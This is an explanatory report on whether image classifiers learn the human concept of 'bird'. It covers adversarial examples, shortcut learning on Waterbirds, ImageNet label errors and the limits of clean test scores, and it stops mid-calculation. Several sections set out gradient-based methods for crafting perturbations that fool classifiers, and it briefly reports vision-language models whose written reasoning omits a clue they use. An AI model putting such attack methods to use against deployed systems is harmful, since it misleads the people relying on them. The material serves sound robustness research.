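# Image classifiers that accept non-birds as birds, and how to tell whether the concept was learned

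## What it means for a classifier to learn the wrong set of birds

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list ("bird", "cat", "truck"). Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labelled photographs rather than from a programmer's description of a bird. Engineers judge a network mainly by its accuracy, the share of new photographs it labels correctly, and good networks score very well. But we can't tell from accuracy on photographs which of all possible images the network would label as birds. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the first adversarial examples, and researchers have since kept finding pictures that networks label completely differently from people.

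In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes about machine learning and epistemology, wrote that people may think they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has in fact learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. He was guardedly hopeful that better training could fix the problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already concluded in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on natural images but fails elsewhere. Davis's wording is useful because it makes a claim about a set. The images that a given network labels as birds form a definite set, and the images that people would call birds form a rougher one.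 The two might match on nearly every photograph while differing almost everywhere else.

### Image space and the bird region

A 224 × 224-pixel colour image, a common input size, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Scaling each number to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness) makes the image a point in a space with 150,528 axes. Image space is the set of all such points. With 256 brightness levels per number, as in ordinary image files, it holds 256 to the power 150,528 images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static.

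Distance in this space is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 150,528 positions. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give the greatest possible distance, between an all-black image and an all-white one, as the square root of 150,528, or about 388. They report that two photographs from ImageNet, the large labelled collection on which researchers train and test many classifiers, are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of up to about 30 leave people's recognition of objects intact, but the same team found carefully chosen changes of that size that disrupt it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put the expected squared distance between two images of random noise at one sixth of the number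 of positions, which for this image size gives a distance of about 158. Two ordinary photographs are therefore nearly as far apart as two images of random noise, so pixel distance is a poor guide to how alike two pictures look.

A classifier gives a label to every point in image space, including points that no camera will ever produce, and its bird region is the set of points it labels as bird. The limited evidence available suggests that this region is more like a large solid body with an irregular surface than a thin sheet or scattered specks around the training photographs. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers could often join two images with the same label by a nearly straight path that never left the label's region, even though a tiny step in some other direction crossed the boundary. *What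 does a deep neural network confidently perceive* (2022) reports that on CIFAR, a family of collections of 32 × 32 images, the region where a network gives one class more than half the probability has close to the full 3,072 dimensions of the space.

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false inclusion is an image inside the bird region that people plainly see as not a bird. A false exclusion is an image outside the region that people plainly see as a bird. Blurred shapes and half-hidden animals count as neither, because people disagree about them. In the rest of this report, an alien set is a bird region that fits ordinary photographs but differs widely from the human concept on other images.

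Confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label, matters when judging a wrong label. The probabilities must add up to one, and the usual lists of labels have no entry for "none of these", so the classifier has to give even an image of static one of its labels. On a list of ten labels, "bird" can win with barely more than a tenth of the probability. A "bird" label on static is therefore weak evidence of a fault if the confidence is unknown, and much stronger evidence if the confidence is 99%. Salvatore and colleagues count an image as belonging to a class only if its probability exceeds 0.9. Even a fixed threshold can mislead when someone compares classifiers, because a probability of 0.9 is routine for standard networks but exceptional for networks trained to resist tampering. Salvatore and colleagues note that standard networks often give 95% or more to the CIFAR-10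 photographs that they label correctly, while the resistant networks give 60 to 70%.

### What training fixes, and what it leaves open

Training starts from random weights. The training program shows the network a labelled photograph and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the answer was. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. For a photograph of a bird, it is about 0.1 if the network gave "bird" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, a list of how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many photographs.

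The quantity that falls during all this is an average over the training photographs. No term in the average refers to any other point of image space. The usual check afterwards has the same limit, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training ones. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, drew the consequence in slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. There are big gaps around every training image, he observed, and a procedure that aims only at the distribution of those images has no reason to behave smoothly in the gaps; the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". (His slide sets ten million images against the dimension of the space, which for 224 × 224 images is actually the smaller number. The gaps come from volume: to place just one example in every combination of "dark half" and "bright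 half" across all the values would take 2 to the power 150,528 images.)

The learning method determines how the classifier labels images that its training examples don't cover. This includes the design of the network, the random starting weights, the order of the photographs, and the size of the steps. In an earlier essay, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis remarks that one would have expected a function with more adjustable numbers than examples to reproduce the examples and return "crazy nonsense" elsewhere. The surprise of the 2010s was that very large networks do well on new inputs. But the success he describes is on new inputs of a familiar kind, and doesn't guarantee success on static or on a photograph that someone has deliberately altered.

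Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before neural network researchers did. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects it to Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations cannot favour one word over the other. People's expectation that emeralds will still be green after that date must therefore come from something other than the observations. Similarly, when two concepts fit a classifier's training images equally well, the learning method determines which one it learns.

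D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different classifiers that score equally well on held-out data. They trained sets of networks that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. The networks scored equally well on the ordinary test but diverged on stress tests, which are sets of images designed to probe a particular behaviour. They found this in every application they tried, from photographs to medical images. Networks from different runs can also disagree on ordinary test images, which *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) discusses as churn. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate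 can give different labels to as many as one photograph in ten.

### Turning the gradient on the pixels

The calculation that improves a network also gives the means of finding its mistakes. The loss depends on the weights and on the image. During training the image stays fixed and the weights move:

new weights = weights − step × (gradient of the loss with respect to the weights).

Hold the weights fixed instead, and the same calculus shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value:

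new image = image + step × (gradient of the loss with respect to the image).

A search for false exclusions starts from a photograph of a bird and repeats steps of this kind to push the image towards the outside of the bird region. A search for false inclusions starts from an image of a truck, or from static, and takes steps that lower the loss for the label "bird". After each step, the program pulls the image back if the total change exceeds the limit the experimenter has set.

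That limit is the perturbation size, which measures how far an image has moved from its starting point. Two common measures are the largest change to any single value and the straight-line distance, and they can give very different numbers for the same change. If every value in a 224 × 224 image shifts by 1/255, which is one brightness level and too little for anyone to notice, the image moves a straight-line distance of about 1.5. A shift of 8/255 in every value moves it about 12.

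Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can be enough by using a very simple classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average size m. If every value changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the changes push the total the same way and the score grows by ε × m × n. If the ups and downs are random, most of them cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical effect is only ε × m × √n. In this simple case, a change chosen with the gradient therefore affects the score √n times as much as a random change of the same size, or about 388 times as much for 150,528 values. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums over short distances for the same thing to happen. This also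 explains why adding random noise to test photographs gives so little warning of the problem.

An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier changes its label while people see no change of content. People have to judge whether the content has changed. As Davis points out, a machine can search for images that raise the loss, but no program can certify that an image still looks like a bird. Because the space of images is continuous, a large enough perturbation turns any picture into any other, and if a bird has visibly become a frog, the classifier should change its label.

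Adversarial training, as Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), replaces each training image with the most damaging version a search can find within a set perturbation size, then adjusts the weights on that version. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a strong search for a harmful perturbation within a set size. A measured value is an upper limit, because a better search may succeed where the last one failed. Both methods give each altered image the label of the nearby photograph without anyone checking it. This is safe only while the perturbations are small, so neither method applies to most of image space. Gaziv and colleagues, for instance, trained networks against perturbations of 1, 3 and 10, measured in straight-line distance, in a space where photographs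 lie 130 apart.

### Two boundaries that fit the same points

We can picture images as points in a square ten units on a side. All the bird photographs, for both training and testing, fall inside a circle of radius 1 near the top right corner, and all the photographs of other things fall inside a circle of the same size near the bottom left. The boundary of the human concept runs around the top circle, so only the images inside it are birds. A classifier's boundary might instead run around the bottom circle, so that every image outside it counts as a bird.

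Both boundaries classify every training and test point correctly. They disagree everywhere outside the two circles, which is about 94% of the square, and every disagreement is a false inclusion.

Adding a crack to the drawing shows false exclusions, which are birds the classifier rejects. Suppose the crack is one hundredth of a unit wide and runs across the middle of the bird circle, missing every training photograph, and the classifier labels everything in it as not bird. The crack covers less than 1% of the circle, so a test with a few dozen photographs would probably miss it, but a gradient search that starts from a nearby photograph has to move only a short distance to reach it. On paper, a single crack is close to only some of the photographs. With 150,528 axes there is far more room, and a boundary can pass very near almost every photograph while almost no photograph falls on the wrong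 side.

Davis recounts an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows something similar in a case where the right answer is known exactly. A network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on ten million new points. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so it passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one in places. Some points on the spheres therefore had to be mislabelled, even though none had appeared in the test.

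A wrong boundary can also be simple. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Test pictures made in the same way cannot show which rule it learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position, a rule no person would have used.

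### Three hypotheses

The star and sphere examples went wrong for different reasons. A bird classifier may have gone wrong for either reason, or there may be little wrong with it. Any test of the classifier has to help separate these three hypotheses about its bird region.

(a) **The human concept with some errors.** The region has roughly the shape people would give it, with occasional mistakes. If this hypothesis is right, the mistakes should cluster where people also hesitate, and moving a clear bird out of the region should take a visible change. Counting errors on photographs cannot show that the hypothesis holds, because the second boundary on the paper square made no errors on photographs and was wrong about nearly everything else. The count has to include other kinds of image, so whether the classifier makes only "some" errors depends heavily on which kinds the tester picks.

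(b) **A predictive pattern that people do not use.** The network relies on a regularity in the photographs that really does go with the label "bird". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that this should be the normal case, because training rewards any signal that predicts the label and does not favor a beak over a faint texture that predicts equally well. In their definitions, y is +1 for a bird and −1 for anything else, and a feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is above zero. It is non-robust if it is useful but that average falls below zero once an adversary may apply the worst small perturbation to each image. A non-robust feature is therefore a real signal that a tiny change can reverse. The hypothesis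 also covers patterns that survive any tiny change to the pixels but are still not what people mean by the word, such as position in the star pictures or grass behind a cow.

(c) **An accident of fitting.** The odd parts of the region are where the boundary happened to end up, and they correspond to nothing in the photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls the adversarial examples that arise this way "adversarial bugs" and describes them as irregular blind spots of a particular trained network.

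The last two hypotheses predict different results from retraining. D'Amour and colleagues observe that if the data reward the wrong rule, two networks trained in the same way should show the same defects, whereas defects that the data don't determine can vary from run to run. A rough first test is therefore to retrain from a new random start and check whether the new network accepts the same odd images.

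Buckner gives a reason not to rely too heavily on transfer between networks as evidence that a pattern is in the birds. Some of what networks respond to may be an artefact of deep learning in general, much as a lens flare is an artefact of cameras. Every camera of a certain type produces flares, and a flare can help predict where the sun is, but it is not part of the scene. An artefact that all networks share would carry over from one to the next and so look like a pattern in the birds.

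A classifier also doesn't have to fit one hypothesis throughout. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out other sources of adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found that attacks on the same network involved both bugs and non-robust features, and think the two probably lie on a continuous spectrum. A bird region might follow the human concept closely around ordinary photographs, shift towards some texture near its edges, and be purely accidental among images of static. To understand a given classifier, we need to find out how much of its bird region each hypothesis accounts for, and where.

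Davis's word "alien" covers both the unused pattern and the accident of fitting, because it describes how the region looks to people, not how it arose. The difference matters when repairing the classifier. Retraining from a new random start will tend to move an accident somewhere else but leave a predictive pattern in place, because the pattern still helps the classifier label the training photographs.

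## Fixing what counts as a bird, and testing on photographs

Before counting false inclusions, testers have to settle who decides that an image shows no bird. Everyone agrees on most photographs, but tests of a bird region soon turn up harder cases, such as wooden ducks, specks over a harbour and birds half hidden by leaves. Testers who decide these cases only after seeing the classifier's answers can make almost any classifier look good or bad.

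### Who decides

A zoologist can examine an animal to say whether it is a bird, but a classifier receives only an image, so its label is usually compared with what a panel of human raters sees in that image. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, bases an image's true label on the distribution of labels that raters give it. Unlike a majority vote, a distribution distinguishes an image that 95 of 100 raters call a bird from one that only 55 do. It also shows how much raters agree with each other, which limits how closely any classifier could match them.

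The panel still needs rules for borderline cases, and these are hard to write in advance. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe relabelling the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use for testing. Their seven trained annotators repeatedly faced questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. The team decided that a toy, drawing or sculpture keeps the label of the thing it depicts, and added a "rendition" mark so that testers can score such images separately. Small objects caused more trouble because the annotators at first had to label everything they could find, so the labels depended on how hard each of them looked. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. Under that rule, a distant bird a few pixels wide gets no label, and a classifier that finds it is marked wrong.

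Testers can reasonably count a photograph of a wooden duck as a bird or a non-bird, as long as they choose before they run the classifier. They can also leave such images out of the test.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues excluded ambiguous images in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). They proposed a public contest in which a classifier must label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. The photographs came from OpenImages, a large public collection, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the resulting dataset has 30,000 images. At least three raters look at each image, and all of them must answer "definitely yes" for one of the two objects and "definitely no" for the other. "Definitely" means that the rater is confident no other rater would disagree. The largest bird or bicycle must fill at least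 half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden, and must be either real or a photorealistic computer rendering.

Requiring a unanimous panel excludes more clear images as the panel grows. If each rater independently hesitates over a clear image 2% of the time, a panel of three passes 94% of clear images, while a panel of 100 passes only 13%.

In the contest, defenders publish a classifier with all its code, and attackers may submit any images they like, up to ten a day. If every rater calls an image a bird and the classifier confidently labels it "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence is broken. The classifier may abstain on all of the attackers' images. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the organisers also run it on a private set of ordinary photographs, where it may abstain on at most a fifth and must label all the rest correctly. The first defence to survive for 90 days would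 win half the prize money.

The main contest seems never to have started. The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks, which included rotating and shifting the images and making small changes to the pixels. According to the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an ordinary undefended network correctly labelled all the clean photographs and 92.2% of the rotated and shifted ones, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of the images from the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on every attack. All these scores allow the classifier to set aside a fifth of the images. The organisers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The software index Ecosyste.ms has a copy of that note dated April 2020, and a second index, Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*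 page, dates the last code change to September 2020.

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence. Brown and colleagues showed that a defender could stop both pixel attacks with a few lines of code that add random noise to the image and round the output to 0 or 1. This hides the information the attacks rely on but doesn't fix the classifier's faults. For this reason, the organisers wanted attackers who could adapt to each defence, but the warm-up had none.

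The rules would also have left untested most of the images that a classifier labels "bird". An attacker's image counts only if every rater sees a bird or a bicycle, so a classifier is not penalized for confidently labeling a truck, a human face or a field of static "bird". It is also not penalized for abstaining on an obvious bird. A classifier could have won the prize even if the images it labeled "bird" were very different from those people would, provided that it never confidently confused birds with bicycles. Brown and colleagues accepted this limit in return for labels that nobody could dispute.

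### A list with no "none of these"

Most classifiers can't abstain, and the reason lies in the last step of their arithmetic. The network computes one score for each label on its list, then converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of a label = exp(its score) ÷ (the sum of exp(score) over all the labels).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Suppose a list has ten labels, and an image scores 2 for "bird" and 0 for each of the others. The probability of "bird" is about 0.45. An image that scores −8 for "bird" and −10 for each of the others gets the same probability, even though its low scores might suggest that it resembles nothing on the list.

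Some false inclusions therefore occur because the list of labels has no correct option. If a list contains "bird" and "truck" but no kitchen utensils, the classifier still has to choose a label for a photograph of a spoon, and we learn little if it chooses "bird". A "bird" label on a clear photograph of a truck is much better evidence against the classifier, because "truck" was on the list. To count false inclusions fairly, testers should start with non-birds whose correct label is on the list and report all other images separately, with the classifier's confidence for each.

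ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 labels has no entry for "bird", but Volkov and colleagues count 59 labels for particular kinds of bird, such as "goldfinch" and "crane". If a network spread its labels evenly over meaningless images, it would label about one in 17 as some kind of bird. Testers also have to choose between counting an image as a bird when its most probable label is a bird and adding up the probabilities of all 59 bird labels. An image that gets 1% for each bird label and 10% for "wall clock" is a clock under the first rule and has a 59% probability of being a bird under the second.

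The problem is common even in ImageNet's own test photographs. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the validation images, nearly 1,900 photographs, contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can answer in their own words, but testers often give them a fixed list of labels. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to choose exactly one of the ImageNet labels, to guess if uncertain, and never to mention uncertainty. This makes their scores comparable with those of ordinary classifiers, but it also prevents them from answering that an image of static shows none of the listed objects, which is the answer we would want.

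A model's score can depend heavily on the answer format. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares two formats. In one, the model answers freely and a program matches its answer to the nearest ImageNet label. In the other, the model chooses from the full list of labels. On the original labels, LLaVA-OV scored 62.0% with free answers and 43.4% with the list, while InternVL3.5 scored 59.2% with free answers and 64.1% with the list. All the models hallucinated most on images that contain nothing from the list.

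### Errors in the labels themselves

Testing a classifier on held-out photographs compares its answers with whatever labels the dataset's makers gave them. ImageNet's makers collected images from the web with automatic tools, then asked online workers to check them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that the workers only had to confirm that an object with the proposed label was in the picture, and saw no alternative labels. A worker shown a heron and asked whether it is a crane may well say yes.

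Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 wildlife experts to check the validation images of wild animals. Of the 2,850 images in the 57 bird classes, 7% had the wrong label. About two thirds of the bird classes had error rates under 5%, but 22% of the "crane" images showed herons and egrets, and 90% of the "goldfinch" images were wrong. The goldfinch label refers to a species of Europe, Africa and Asia, but most of the wrong images showed the American goldfinch.

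Nearly all of these errors are harmless when testing whether a classifier has learned "bird", because an American goldfinch is still a bird. The only non-birds that Luccioni and Rolnick mention among the bird images are a ground squirrel and a hawkmoth. The labels are much more reliable for "bird" than for any one species, so it makes sense to test the broader concept first.

The range of birds is narrower than the labels suggest, though. In the "jay" class, 62% of the images show the blue jay of North America, one of 49 species. Of the 25 species that have a class of their own, 60% live in the United States, which has only 8.4% of the world's bird species. A classifier could reject many of the world's less familiar birds and still score almost as well on this test.

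Relabelling everything doesn't fully settle which labels are correct either. Kisel and colleagues compared several earlier attempts to correct the validation set and found that only 33% of the images had identical labels in every study that had reviewed them. In their own later work, Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, counting those on images that fit no class, and found that a third of the images deserve more than one label. Their annotators were not wildlife experts, so the earlier expert check is probably the better guide for bird species.

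Wrong labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. The best network that Volkov and colleagues tested was EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels. On the 48,114 images that show something on the list, it matched the original labels 91.33% of the time and the corrected ones 91.38% of the time. About 4,150 of these images had a wrong original label. The network's correct answers on the other images are too few to account for its score on the original labels. At least 1,370 of its matches must have come from the mislabelled images, so it repeated the original mistake on at least a third of them. The likely reason is that the training labels came from the same process and contain the same mistakes. A network can learn labellers' habitual mistakes like any other pattern that predicts the label, and an ordinary held-out test counts those mistakes as correct answers.

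The multimodal models gained most from the correction. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%. Both still scored well below the specialised networks, but they answered in free text that a program had to match to a label, so part of the gap may come from the matching.

### Birds on the wrong background

Photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a network could learn to rely on the water, much as the star and moon network relied on position. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to expose this kind of shortcut. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. The network must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land,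 and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

The test divides the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and measures accuracy on the worst group as well as the average. In 2019 a standard network labelled every training image correctly, including all the exceptions. It scored 97.3% on new images with the same mixture of backgrounds, but 60.0% on the worst group, where guessing would give 50%.

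Sagawa and colleagues then changed what the training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all images, their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), lowers the average loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise, over the weights, the largest of the four groups' average losses.

By itself, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%. A large network can memorise the 56 exceptions, and then even the worst group has almost no loss left for the method to reduce. Stopping training early, before the network could memorise them, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. Ordinary training stopped early reached only 6.7%, so that network was relying almost entirely on the background.

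These scores are old, but newer models show the same weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Without any training for the Waterbirds task, CLIP scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% in the worst group, and SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Some of the errors may come from the wording, since "waterbird" has no sharp visual meaning, but the gap between the average and the worst group suggests that the models rely partly on the background. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports 52.3% in the worst group for a network trained on a randomly chosen subset of the data. Choosing a subset with more of the unusual combinations raised this to 63.7%, so a shortage of those combinations explains only part of the failure.

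As a remedy, Zaazou and Thomas paste each cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds and average the lists of numbers the network uses to represent the resulting images, so that the backgrounds' contributions largely cancel out. They then train the network to produce that average for the bird on any background. Worst-group accuracy rose above 90%, even when the later training for the task included waterbirds only on water.

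A control experiment in the same paper shows how misleading a good score on pasted images can be. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averages with two arbitrary targets, one for each class. In the worst group, the network still scored 90.2% on a synthetic test that resembled its training images, but only 11.7% on real photographs. It had learned to ignore backgrounds in the synthetic images but had lost most of what it had previously learned about birds.

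Waterbirds also mislabels three land species as "waterbird". *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that this mistake made a deliberately harder version of the test look easier than the original. The test works only for a shortcut that someone has already thought of, because experimenters have to divide the images by background in advance. It can show that a network uses the background, which gives us reason to fear false exclusions such as a duck in a car park. But every image contains a bird, so the test can't show whether the network would accept an empty pond as a bird. Testers would need photographs of ponds, nests and feeders with no birds in them to check that.

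*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises Waterbirds as contrived and offers a successor for vision-language models, built around associations that are usually right but not reliable. Asking a model about its shortcuts cannot replace such tests. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), every vision-language model tested often cited the surroundings in its written reasoning about Waterbirds images, but none cited gender in a similar test with celebrity faces, where gender is a misleading clue to hair colour.

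### Odd angles, misleading textures and hard photographs

Most photographers show an object from its usual side. For a dataset called ObjectNet, Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph things in their homes at randomly assigned rotations, from assigned viewpoints and in assigned rooms. The networks of the time performed 40 to 45% worse on these photographs than on the usual tests. Current models do better. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP 2 on 18,574 ObjectNet images. The two models agreed on the label for 11,916 of them, and that label matched the official one about 91% of the time, so each model was right on at least 58% of all the images. ObjectNet contains household objects and no live birds, so these results are only indirect evidence of how a bird classifier might handle a swift seen from directly below.

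A network may recognise a bird by its outline or by its feathers. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images that combine the shape of one thing and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard ImageNet network about 22%. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues later found that changing only the wording of the prompt could raise a vision-language model's share of shape answers from 49% to 72%, still well below the share for people.

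A network that relies on texture is likely to make both kinds of mistake. It may accept a feather boa and reject a line drawing of a heron. Volkov and colleagues' results on toys and drawings fit this. Among photographs that should have a single label, EfficientNetV2, a network trained only on labelled images, scored 88.8% overall but 79.0% on renditions, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 77.9% to 75.6%. However, drawings differ from photographs in more than texture, so the drop doesn't show that texture is the cause.

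For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected unaltered photographs and kept those that a standard network, ResNet-50, mislabelled. The resulting test, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. Another network of the same era, not used to select the images, labelled only about 2% of them correctly, so networks of that generation shared many of their errors. By the same reasoning as for ObjectNet, the figures from Volkov and colleagues imply that GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 each label at least 40% of ImageNet-A correctly.

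A low score on ImageNet-A shows that a classifier can fail on ordinary, unaltered photographs. It doesn't measure how often this happens, because the collectors discarded the photographs that ResNet-50 got right. This selection also favors mislabeled photographs. If a photograph of a heron is labeled "crane", a network that correctly answers "heron" is marked wrong, and the photograph goes into the test. When GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, it differed from the official label 14.8% of the time on ImageNet-A, against 2.6% for the same classes in the corrected ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimate from this that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong. It is therefore worth looking at the photograph behind a surprising failure before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

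### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 photographs that testers drew at random from some source. If its true error rate on that source is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) to the power 10,000. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%.

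If the error rate were above 0.03%, a run with no errors would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 0.03% a 95% confidence bound. For any large sample with no errors, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A single error would raise it to about 0.047%.

The bound covers all the photographs together, and birds may be a small part of them. If the sample contains 500 birds and 9,500 other things, the bound on false inclusions is still about 0.03%, but the bound on false exclusions is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. The bound is much looser for rarer kinds of photograph. If one photograph in a thousand shows a bird indoors, the sample will contain about ten of them, and ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. A kind that makes up one photograph in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, in which case the classifier could be wrong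 about every such photograph and still pass.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are right. If a few percent were wrong, even a perfect classifier would appear to make hundreds of errors in 10,000 photographs, and someone would have to inspect each one. Inspecting only the disagreements isn't enough, because a classifier that has learned the labellers' mistakes will repeat them. To support a bound of 0.03%, the testers would need new labels from people who haven't seen the classifier's answers.

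Most importantly, the bound applies only to further random draws from the same source. In the spheres experiment from *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the network made no errors on ten million points, which bounds its error rate at about three in ten million. That bound may well have been correct, even though the network's decision boundary was in the wrong place. A random sample of photographs contains no static and no pictures altered to mislead the classifier. An attacker who follows the gradient searches for images that the classifier gets wrong, and the 0.03% bound does not estimate how often that search will succeed.

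## Testing small changes to real photographs

A gradient search can show how close a photograph is to the edge of the region the classifier labels "bird", which an error count can't measure. The result is valid only if people still see the same thing in the altered photograph. Standard tests omit this check, which matters more as classifiers become harder to fool.

### The first false ostriches

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem. Call the photograph x, the wrong label l, and the change r, which is a list with one number for each pixel value. The task is to

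make the straight-line length of r as small as possible, while the classifier gives x + r the label l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

An exact solution is out of reach for a large network, so they looked for the r that minimises

c × (size of r) + (loss of x + r for the label l).

The number c sets the penalty for changing the image. If c is too high, the photograph hardly changes and keeps its label, so c was tuned until a small change flipped the label.

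They ran the search on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, with "ostrich" as the wrong label. They picked the photographs at random, and AlexNet labelled every altered version an ostrich. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that one of the originals showed a dog. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels. For a 224 × 224 image, that is a straight-line distance of about 2.5, whereas two photographs are typically 130 apart.

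AlexNet labelled the altered dog an ostrich, so it wrongly counted a dog as a bird. The same method also pushed images out of a category. A second network, trained to tell cars from everything else, recognised a random selection of cars but failed to recognise them after changes that people could barely see. Szegedy and colleagues reported finding such a change for every image and every network they studied.

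Random noise lowers accuracy far less than changes designed to cause errors. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, designed changes averaging about 0.06 in size reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits.

To test the bird concept, a tester should search for small changes that make the classifier reject a bird and for small changes that make it accept a non-bird, using the combined probability of all the bird labels. Robust accuracy, the usual published score, doesn't separate these two kinds of failure. It counts any wrong label as a failure, so on ImageNet a goldfinch relabeled as a jay counts against the classifier even though both labels are birds. It also counts photographs that the classifier got wrong before any change was made.

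### Why tiny changes add up

The argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made about simple sums is easier to appreciate with numbers. Suppose a classifier has two labels, "bird" and "truck", and computes the difference between their scores by multiplying each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, taking a single value from black to full brightness shifts the difference by only about 0.01. Now change every value by 4/255, or four brightness levels, in whichever direction favours "bird":

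4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 23.6.

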